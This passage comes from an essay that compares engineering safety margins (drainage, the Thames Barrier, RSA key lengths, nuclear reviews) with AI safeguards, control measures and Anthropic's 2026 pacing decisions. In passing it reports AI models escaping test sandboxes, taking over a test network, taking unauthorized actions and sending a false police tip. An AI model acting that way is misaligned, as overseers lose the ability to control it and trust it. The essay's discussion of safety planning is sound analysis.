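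Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, against the older standard and found that they fell short. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or included a process for estimating probabilities. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so some of these details are out of date.

They argue that nobody can list all the dangers of a much more capable system, but they still ask for numbers because they think even a guess is useful if it includes the uncertainty and others can challenge it. Bazalgette's rough forecast of 12 days of overflow a year supports this view, because publishing it gave later engineers something to check.

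In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the terms of safety engineering without its rigour. They write for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and focus mainly on military AI. Traditionally, society decides how much risk to accept, engineers turn that into a figure, and a safety case argues that the system meets it. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. For a single safety function, the strictest of four standard levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target itself.

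Khlaaf and Myers West have a strong case about who should choose the figure. Bazalgette chose the quarter of an inch of rain himself, but government referees challenged it, and the work went ahead only after Parliament had granted the powers to build. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that nobody can judge safety without a specific use, just as aviation regulators don't certify a "generic" vehicle. This is a good objection to a design basis for a whole model, but it is weaker against one for a filter with a defined job.

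Kapoor and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether capability is the right load to measure. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think society will feel the effects only as fast as people and organisations change. Two of them set out this view earlier in the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, capability is more like the rain that falls on a street than the water that reaches the sewer. Street drains limit how much rain gets through, as they did in Waltham Forest in 2021.

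Slow adoption may well give employers and schools time to adjust. It gives much less protection against attackers, who can use a new model as soon as they get it. It gives none against a model that breaks out of a developer's test environment before anyone has adopted it, as OpenAI's models did. Capability is still the relevant load on the safeguards against those dangers.

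## Can a safety margin be designed to grow or expire?

Engineers can design a safety margin to grow or expire, and in several industries they already do. London's flood planners move the dates in their plan for the Thames when their measurements change. Cryptographers publish the years in which keys should go out of use, and many nuclear operators have to justify their old reactors afresh every ten years. Each method depends on a forecast of the load, and forecasts of AI progress differ by about twenty years. AI developers therefore need methods that still work when the forecast is poor.

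### Rain without a fixed climate

A return period assumes that the chance of a flood stays the same from year to year, which hydrologists call stationarity. Rain and river flow can still vary a great deal, but if those odds stay constant, a long record of past floods is a fair guide to future ones. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that the climate was changing too much for engineers to keep this as their default assumption. They called for a replacement but didn't have one to offer.

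Several hydrologists defended the old assumption. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, made the most practical objection. A model with changing odds requires an estimate of the rate of change as well as the odds, usually from the same short record, and each extra estimate adds uncertainty. That uncertainty is worth accepting only if the model corrects a larger error. The engineer also needs a known cause whose effect over time can be calculated and checked against the data. Urban growth qualifies if someone has recorded how much of the land is paved. A climate projection may not, and an unreliable one could make the design less accurate than if the engineer had ignored the change.

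Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would treat an unpredictable change as extra spread. Suppose a river's yearly peak typically varies by 3 feet around its average (one standard deviation), and the average shifts at random by 4 feet. The combined variation is √(3² + 4²), or 5 feet. The engineer builds for this wider range without claiming to know which way the average will move. Lins and Cohn (2011) similarly suggested in *Stationarity* that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that nobody can check.

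Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, conceded that climate models were uncertain and insufficiently tested, but they objected to waiting for proof. A growing trend can stay hidden in a noisy record for years, and an engineer who assumes there is no trend may build something that is too small and has to last for decades. Milly and colleagues also pointed out that anyone who widens the range of conditions expected in the future has already accepted that the odds change. They still had no replacement for stationarity, the assumption that those odds stay the same.

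The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Both would allow for growth they could explain, such as the spread of paving in London, and they differed mainly over how far to trust a projection. Hardly anyone proposes that AI capability will stay constant, so the critics' warning about projections is the more useful part of the debate for AI. A developer knows some causes of growth in capability, such as more computation, but can't calculate which abilities they will bring. A forecast of computation might therefore pass Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's test, but a forecast of hacking skill two years from now would not. A developer who needs the second kind of forecast should plan for a wide range of outcomes.

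### Adding the forecast to the design storm

In England, the Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments* requires anyone planning a new development to increase the design rainfall by a projected local percentage, which depends on how long the development will last. The percentage is a central estimate for the 2050s if the development's life ends by 2060, a central estimate for the 2070s if it ends between 2061 and 2100, and a higher estimate if it ends later. Homes count as lasting at least 100 years, so new ones must be safe from surface flooding in a 1-in-100-year storm with the higher estimate added.

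These percentages are less certain than they look. The central figure is the middle result from a set of 12 climate model runs, and FUTURE DRAINAGE's *Guidance for applying rainfall uplifts* warns that the set is too small to give that figure a probability. The higher figure is a kind of "reasonable worst case". The agency adopted the new allowances in 2022, six years after publishing the previous ones, but drains built to such allowances may last a century.

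A method that depends on an official forecast also depends on officials publishing it. The US weather agency NOAA is preparing Atlas 15, the first national rainfall standard to account for future trends. One volume covers present-day rainfall odds, and a second adjusts them using climate models. According to the Daily Herald, work on the second volume stopped for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of it.

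The AI counterpart is a safeguard built for the most capable model or attacker that the developer expects it to face during its service life. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a safeguard meant to last a year has to withstand a tenfold increase in load, compared with a 3.3-fold increase at the long-run average of 210 days. English planners face a much smaller spread. For the south-east coast, the agency's two main allowances for sea level rise between 2000 and 2125 are 1.2 and 1.6 metres, so a cautious builder can choose the higher one.

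A developer can partly test the filters on its public model by keeping its best model unreleased and using it to attack them. If the filters withstand the attacks, the developer has measured some margin against AI attackers, though only for the public model.

### Walls first, a barrier later

London plans to strengthen its flood defences as the sea rises, so it doesn't need a single figure for sea level at the end of the century. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, is based on a rise of 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the first five-year review. London will raise the walls and embankments in stages, then upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London that closes when a dangerously high tide is coming. The agency is keeping all the options for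 that last step open.

Ten indicators tell the planners how fast the need is approaching. Most of them appear as headings in the ten-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021):

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the flood defences
- the operation of the Thames Barrier
- people, property and critical infrastructure
- erosion and deposition
- habitat
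- land-use planning
- public and institutional attitudes to flood risk

The indicators cover the defences' capacity as well as the load on them. A deteriorating wall loses margin even if the sea level doesn't rise, and the 2021 review found that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten.

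The planners also set thresholds by which each improvement must be finished. Climate London (2021) lists these thresholds, which include an average of 50 barrier closures a year and a 1-in-1,000-year water level above 6.5 metres at the barrier or above 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. Both levels are measured from Britain's standard zero for heights.

The limit on closures protects the barrier's reliability, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. The planners can also reduce the number of closures. Higher walls upstream let the barrier stay open on moderately high tides, and the agency intends to stop closing it for smaller river floods. Brand and Haigh helped set the deadlines with a tool that simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. The simulations include sea level, tides, storm surges, river flow and improvements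 in forecasting.

The planners calculate the latest date for a decision by subtracting the lead time from the date when a limit is likely to be reached. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* requires the barrier's upgrade or successor to be in place by 2070. The agency must choose it by 2040, which leaves thirty years to design, approve and build it. The existing barrier came into use in 1982, twenty-nine years after the flood that prompted it.

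### The dates keep moving forward

The plan's first full revision, in 2023, brought two of its dates forward. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) gives the deadlines for the walls, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the date of the decision.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
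| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |

In 2012 London had until 2065 to raise its upstream walls, but by 2023 the deadline had moved to 2050. Measurements gave good reason for concern, since the sea in the estuary rose by an average of 1.43 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but by 3.6 mm a year after 1990, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The planners could still adjust for the fifteen-year error because they found it with 27 years left and had not yet committed to a particular barrier.

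The next change may be harder to accommodate. In August 2026 the agency added a summary of its fifteen-year review to the plan's page. Later that month, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Britain would have to build a new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. If the 20 years count from 2070, London needs the barrier by 2050. A decision in 2040 would then leave ten years for work the planners had expected to take thirty.

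An AI developer could copy the method by choosing indicators of both load and capacity, stating the capability at which the next safeguard must be ready, and starting work early enough to finish by then. Touzet and colleagues already want developers to track indicators of the risk and of the controls on it. If the next safeguard takes six months to build and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has to start when models reach 32% of the capability the current safeguard can handle. If capability doubles every 210 days, the developer can wait until 55%. A developer who waited until 55% would finish about three months late if capability then grew at the faster rate. Frequent measurements would help the developer notice the faster growth before models reached 55%.

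Thames planners can also wait longer between checks than AI developers can. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rises 18 mm between five-yearly checks, or 2% of the rise the plan assumes, whereas AI capability can more than triple in six months.

### Keys with a retirement date

For decades, cryptographers have had to plan for attackers whose abilities grow almost as fast as AI capability. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, depends on a public number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures. Longer numbers are harder to factor, but attackers' computers and methods improve, so a key of any fixed length becomes weaker every year.

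Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned this into a timetable in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They started from an older American standard with a 56-bit key, which they assumed had been strong enough for commercial use in 1982. They then assumed that:

- the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months;
- an attacker's budget doubles every ten years;
- factoring methods become twice as effective every 18 months.

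Together these add 1.43 doublings a year, so the attacker's strength doubles about every 8.4 months and grows by a factor of more than 400 million over twenty years. For each year, Lenstra and Verheul calculated the shortest key that would withstand an attack that year. By their table, a 1024-bit RSA key was long enough until about 2002, and a 2048-bit key until the early 2020s.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for AI hacking tasks, which is nearly the same. Cryptographers could keep up because they can add margin with little extra computation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates a 1024-bit key at 80 bits of security and a 2048-bit key at 112. Each bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so the longer key is about four billion times harder to break, while the owner needs at most about eight times as much computation to sign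 a message. Nobody knows how to make a misuse filter four billion times harder to defeat.

Standards bodies can use such projections to set official retirement dates. NIST originally planned for American federal agencies to stop protecting new data with 1024-bit RSA after 2010, but later let them sign with such keys until the end of 2013 and check old signatures after that. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed ending all use of RSA after 2035, because a large enough quantum computer could break keys of any practical length. Longer keys protect against gradual progress in code-breaking, but agencies would need a different method to protect against such a computer.

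### A late test of 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. An organisation that met NIST's deadline had stopped signing with these keys almost thirteen years earlier, so it was protected against a kind of attacker that Lenstra and Verheul had not described.

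Their forecast was not especially accurate. In 2020 the largest RSA number publicly factored was 829 bits long, well short of the 1024 bits they had listed as safe only until 2002. As far as the public record shows, they had overestimated the attackers, and people moved to longer keys sooner than they needed to. Underestimating the attackers would have exposed everyone's data, so pessimism made sense when longer keys needed so little extra computation.

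The announcement matters most to organisations that kept the old keys or still rely on old signatures. Old keys can remain on forgotten machines after the published date. Retirement also comes too late to protect a message that someone has already copied, because the thief can keep it until there are better methods for breaking the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule accounts for this risk. If data must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the owner is already late when *x* + *y* exceeds the number of years until someone can break the current encryption.

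Under this rule, an expiry date works properly only for a model that the company runs on its own servers. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw the copies, so declaring that a safeguard has expired protects no one. A safeguard inside such a model therefore has to withstand every removal method that anyone invents for as long as the model is dangerous.

### Reactors that have to qualify again

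Nuclear operators can't replace a reactor as easily as a key, so many countries require them to justify its safety again at regular intervals. The IAEA's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends a review about every ten years, covering 14 subjects that include the condition and ageing of the equipment, outside hazards, the plant's safety record, lessons from other plants, human factors and emergency planning. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as the ones it was built to. They decide which improvements are reasonable and whether the plant can run safely until the next review.

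A nuclear plant's safety margin can grow during its life. In 2021 the French nuclear regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond forty years. EDF, which operates them, had to make improvements that would bring their safety closer to that of its newest design. The United States relies instead on continuous inspection, forty-year licences and renewals of up to twenty years.

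A safety review doesn't protect people if the operator can ignore its result. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and in 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for more study instead of building higher defences, and no rule required it to act. The tsunami of March 2011 reached roughly 14 to 15 metres at the site. In its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA found that Japan's periodic reviews and reassessments of hazards had fallen short of international practice.

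Scheduled re-testing is the obvious AI counterpart, but it copies only part of the nuclear method. Nuclear reviewers also judge whether an old plant would be acceptable now, and AI reviewers could do the same for models released a year ago. The models' abilities may have changed little, but attackers have better tools, and customers may have connected the models to new systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already an old model when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

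Ten years is a reasonable interval between safety reviews for a reactor because its licensed power output stays the same unless the regulator approves an increase. An AI developer that reviews a safeguard at fixed intervals assumes that capability won't outgrow it before the next review. The review can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which people write safety documents to confirm a decision they have already made.

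### Safety cases that lapse

A safety case can lapse when a model reaches a stated capability, whatever the date, which is roughly how the sketch by Buhl and colleagues works. Their approach treats a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so when the case lapses, the developer loses the justification for running the model, even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

The sketch allows for one year of gains from better prompting and tools, based on a forecast included in its evidence. If progress is twice as fast as forecast, that allowance runs out after six months. A case that expires at a set level of capability would lapse then, but one that expires on a date one year ahead would stay in force for another six months. A developer should therefore make the condition a level of capability and add a date only in case the tests stop working.

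Even with a well-chosen condition, someone has to notice that the model has met it. Feakins and colleagues recall an old complaint in safety engineering about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody opens again after approval. The developer also has to keep measuring after a test saturates or outsiders find a better way to use the model. Touzet and colleagues want risk estimates updated with new evaluations, incidents and the results of deliberate attacks, and the same evidence could trigger a lapse.

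If a safety argument expires before the next safeguard is ready, the company has to withdraw the model, restrict it or break its own rule. The more customers depend on the model, the more tempted the company will be to keep using the old argument past its expiry date. NIST gave 1024-bit signatures three extra years, which suggests that even a standards body with no commercial stake will sometimes postpone a deadline.

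### Two forecasts, twenty years apart

Developers can find a forecast of AI progress for almost any date they like. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland and colleagues. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

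*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster chose 2047.

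Some of the gap exists because the questions differed. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job, so it should come sooner. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI advanced quickly. But the AI Futures forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, and the date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's median dates.

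Near-term forecasts have also missed, as Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons did within the year. A developer can't wait for the forecasters to agree, but can choose how far ahead a safeguard depends on them. The two doubling times used earlier show how much this matters:

| How far ahead the developer must forecast | Growth if capability doubles every 210 days | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
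|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 37 times | about 1,000 times |

If a developer uses the wrong doubling time, a one-month forecast can be off by about 10%, but the same mistake makes a three-year forecast wrong by a factor of more than 25.

### The least demanding method

A safety case that lapses at a stated capability depends least on an accurate forecast, because it lapses sooner if models improve faster than expected. But it needs accurate tests and a company that will abide by the results, and both are in short supply. Even so, the next test can reveal an error in the previous one, while an error in a three-year forecast may stay hidden until the safeguard has failed.

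The Thames method comes next, because its planners need a good forecast only as far ahead as their lead time. It also gets the replacement started, which a lapsing safety case can't do. A developer could sensibly use both, setting an early trigger to start work on the next safeguard and a later limit at which the old safety case lapses. If the forecast is wrong, the model may be out of service for a while, but it won't run with a safeguard it has outgrown.

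Choosing a design rainfall or a key length takes a lot of foresight, because the figure has to last for the whole life of a building or a secret. Cryptographers can tolerate large errors because longer keys take little extra computation, and builders benefit because rainfall patterns change slowly, but AI safeguards have neither advantage. A ten-year nuclear review takes less foresight, but only because a reactor's load barely grows between reviews.

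Shortening the time needed to replace a safeguard may improve AI safety more than better forecasts would, because a developer who can replace one within a month has little need for a forecast.

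## What should happen once the margin is gone?

Once the load exceeds capacity, the operator should send the excess where it does the least harm, then stop adding load until more capacity is ready. Both steps go better with a plan made in advance. Drainage engineers, nuclear regulators and some American sewer authorities have such plans, while AI companies improvised several of theirs during 2026.

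### Roads as spare drains

Some storms will always be too big for the pipes. In 2006 CIRIA, a British research body for the construction industry, published *Designing for exceedance in urban drainage*, a guide to handling the excess water. The designer works out where the water will run once the pipes are full, then shapes the ground to keep it away from buildings. A road between high kerbs can serve as a channel, and a car park or sports field as a temporary pond.

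If a council lowered a one-hectare playing field by half a metre, the field could hold 5,000 cubic metres, which is all the water from 50 mm of rain on 10 hectares of roofs and paving. Large areas of London received that much rain in July 2021. The pitch would be unusable for a few days, but fewer homes would flood.

Bazalgette's overflow weirs follow the same principle. England has about 15,000 such outlets, and 13,350 of them discharge into rivers, according to *River Water Quality and Storm Overflows*, a report by CIWEM, a professional body for water managers. The harm falls on wildlife and river users instead of householders. More people now use rivers for recreation, and some overflows run even in dry weather, which weakens the engineers' possible defence that few people would be in a river during a storm.

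If an emergency outlet costs its operator little, using it can become routine, and by then it may be expensive to close. CIWEM cites an assessment that puts the cost of reducing the spills at between £18 billion and £600 billion, depending on how far the work goes.

### How a model could fail less badly

A company that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over a sewer engineer. Rainwater has to go somewhere, but the company can refuse a request. It can also choose how much of the service to give up:

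| Response | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Switch off a risky function, such as web access | Customers with a legitimate use for it |
| Pass some requests to a weaker model | Customers with difficult work |
| Limit access to approved users | Everyone the company hasn't approved |
| Shut the model down | Everyone who depends on it |

The right response depends on the danger. If a filter on biological weapons is weak, the company can block that subject and leave the rest of the service running. If the model is attacking other people's computers, the company should shut it down. A shutdown can also do harm if a hospital relies on the model, so customers like this need a simpler fallback that their staff have already practised using.

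The emergency control must not depend on whatever has failed. In 2021 the high tide shut some of London's overflows just as the storm filled the sewers. Similarly, a shutdown command is useless if it has to pass through a network that the model has taken over. None of these responses works for a model that people have downloaded.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the American government forced the harshest of these responses on Anthropic by applying export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

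Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that Fable 5 would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. The filter probably can't always tell debugging from a search for flaws to attack, so ordinary programmers also lost some access to the newer model.

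Starting with the harshest measure can be sensible while nobody knows how serious a danger is, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no way to sort its users. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could still use other models. If Anthropic had already had a list of approved defenders, they might have avoided most of the wait.

Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, presents the withdrawal as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. Four months later, the government still hadn't published its framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, points out that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and even who has access to it. If a company hasn't seen a limit, it can't plan how to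 make the failure milder when that limit is exceeded.

### A wave higher than the design

A flooded playing field dries out, but nobody can undo a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear regulators therefore want operators to prepare for loads above the design basis as well. At Fukushima Daiichi, two loads exceeded it on the same afternoon in March 2011. Liu gives these figures, in which *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

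| | Design basis | March 2011 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground shaking | 0.46 *g* | 0.56 *g* | 22% |
| Tsunami height | 5.7 m | About 14 m | 146% |

The three reactors that were running shut down as designed, and diesel generators took over when the earthquake cut off outside power. Then the tsunami flooded the generators, the power distribution equipment and the controls. Without cooling, the cores of all three reactors melted.

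The excess shaking may not have done any direct damage, because engineers build some reserve into structures. But a generator works normally until floodwater reaches it, and then it stops. Nuclear engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, where slightly more load causes far more damage. Units 5 and 6 stood on higher ground, kept emergency diesel power and stayed cool.

Designing for a higher wave, such as the 15.7 metres that TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008, would have helped, but it is hard to know how high is enough. Liu lists tsunamis from 1704 to 1933 that averaged 22.8 metres, and calculates that adding one standard deviation would have given a design height of 29.5 metres. That is probably too high, because a list of great tsunamis leaves out the small ones, and the same wave can reach very different heights along one coast. Whatever height TEPCO had chosen, a higher wave would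 still have been possible, so the plant also needed a way to cope with flooding.

In 2022 a Tokyo court held former TEPCO executives liable for 13 trillion yen, about $95 billion, for failing to prepare the Fukushima plant for a tsunami. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2025 because it didn't think they could have foreseen the tsunami.

### Suppose the defence has already failed

Within weeks of the accident, European leaders called for "stress tests" of all the EU's nuclear plants. Operators calculated how strong an earthquake or flood each plant could take before it reached a "cliff edge", where a slightly stronger one would do far more damage. They then assumed that the plant had lost all its electricity, its main source of cooling water, or both, however unlikely that was, and worked out how long the staff would have before the fuel overheated. Experts from other countries checked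 the results.

In October 2012 the European Commission reported that staff at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore power or cooling if either failed. Nearly every plant needed improvements, which the Commission estimated would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total. In France, EDF added a protected emergency generator to each reactor and set up a rapid response force.

The American nuclear regulator ordered plants to plan a response in three stages, using installed equipment first, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally help from elsewhere. The industry opened depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send equipment to any American plant within 24 hours. A portable pump is useful whether a flood, a fire or a mistake has stopped the main ones, so its owner doesn't have to predict the cause.

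This preparation has limits. Liu warns that the relaxed criteria engineers use for design extension conditions don't adequately cover events nobody foresaw.

An AI company could run the same exercise. It would assume that someone has defeated the misuse filter, or that a model has escaped its sandbox, without asking how likely that is. Staff would then list the remaining safeguards against serious harm and compare the time they would need to react with the time they would have.

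Some companies would probably be slow to detect an intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's hardened test network took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while it took two months for anyone to detect and report Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The models and the stakes were very different, but a company that took two months to notice a real intrusion would be far too late to prevent the damage.

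The AI counterparts of portable pumps are fairly cheap. They include a separate way to cut a model's connections, backups that it can't reach, and emergency contacts at organisations it might attack. A company can set these up without forecasting what the model can do. But they won't help if someone steals the model, because the company can't get the copy back. Protection against theft has to be ready before the model exists, so a company that doesn't have it ready has a good reason to delay training.

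### Sewers closed to new houses

Every new house connected to an overloaded sewer makes the overload worse. English water companies have little control over these connections. CIWEM explains that the companies have a legal duty to keep their areas drained, and that planners must consult them on local plans but not on individual planning applications.

Pennsylvania requires sewer owners to report on load and capacity every year. If they expect an overload within five years, they must submit a plan to prevent it. If the system is already overloaded, they must start work on more capacity at once and refuse new connections, with exceptions for cases such as a public health hazard.

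In 1970 Maryland's health authorities stopped new connections in large parts of the suburbs around Washington, D.C., because the sewage system was overloaded. The ban was about five years old when landowners challenged it in federal court and lost, in *Smoke Rise v. Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission* (1975). The court accepted a delay of that length while the authorities were working in good faith to add capacity. A ban like this stops the overload from growing but doesn't reduce the sewage from existing homes. It mostly burdens landowners who can't build and people looking for a home, while residents who are already connected give up nothing.

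Such a ban can last for decades if nobody builds more capacity. In 1988 regulators barred new septic tanks in most of Los Osos, a small town on the Californian coast, to protect its groundwater. This halted most construction, but existing homes kept their tanks while residents fought over where to put a sewage works and how to pay for it. The works did not open until 2016.

### Anthropic delays a model

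On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced limits that resemble a connection ban. In the essay announcing them, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable but that companies had to slow down enough to steer safely.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted it. Three months before that report, Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, described an earlier pause that was a response to such actions.

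Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models, even though the filters had become much harder to defeat. The company restricted its own use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

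Of these, the release pause is closest to Pennsylvania's rule, because it ends when the filters are good enough, regardless of the date. Existing customers keep their service, just as homes already connected to the sewer do. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, remain available.

### Six weeks or three days?

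*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, based on the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a complete six-week halt would prevent about 30% growth, while a delay of two or three days would prevent less than 2%.

A major reason for the difference is that Anthropic's other research continues. Rojas reports that Amodei expects smaller experiments to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. The estimate also depends on a debatable model of AI progress, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

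Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, because six weeks could be enough for Anthropic to lose its lead and still hardly change the date on which some company builds a dangerous model.

The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply again to every new frontier model. The same forecasters estimated the effect of two such waiting periods:

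| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3½–5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. Amodei recommends the longer wait for legislation. The estimate for that wait relies on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

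Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to a driver slowing down in thick fog near the Grand Canyon instead of stopping. Even if six more generations of Claude separate self-improving AI from the most dangerous level, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. This is a strong objection to relying on the 14 days for protection. It is a weaker objection to using them as a trial run, and Lifland thinks the practice is useful.

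### Rivals keep building

When Maryland closed its sewers to new houses, no rival authority could connect houses to the same pipes, but Anthropic can only restrict its own models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

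How much competition matters depends on the danger. Whatever its rivals do, a company that pauses prevents accidents that its own next model would have caused, such as an escape during training. A pause gives much less protection against criminals, who can switch to another company's model.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long a slowdown must last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

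Amodei concedes that Anthropic's position at the front speeds up the field, but argues that it also gives the company more power to spread good safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, and he considers those practices badly inadequate.

Legislation could bind rivals too, at least within one country. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because his proposal rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power.

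Amodei's version is closer to Pennsylvania's rule and, like that rule, depends mainly on someone being able to measure capacity. Sewer owners can do this, but AI companies mostly can't yet measure the capacity of their safeguards. A limit on computing power would slow the growth of the load even if nobody knew how much margin remained, so it looks like the safer choice until the measurements improve.

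### Keeping the model indoors

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen mostly anonymous sources, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. OpenAI did confirm new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

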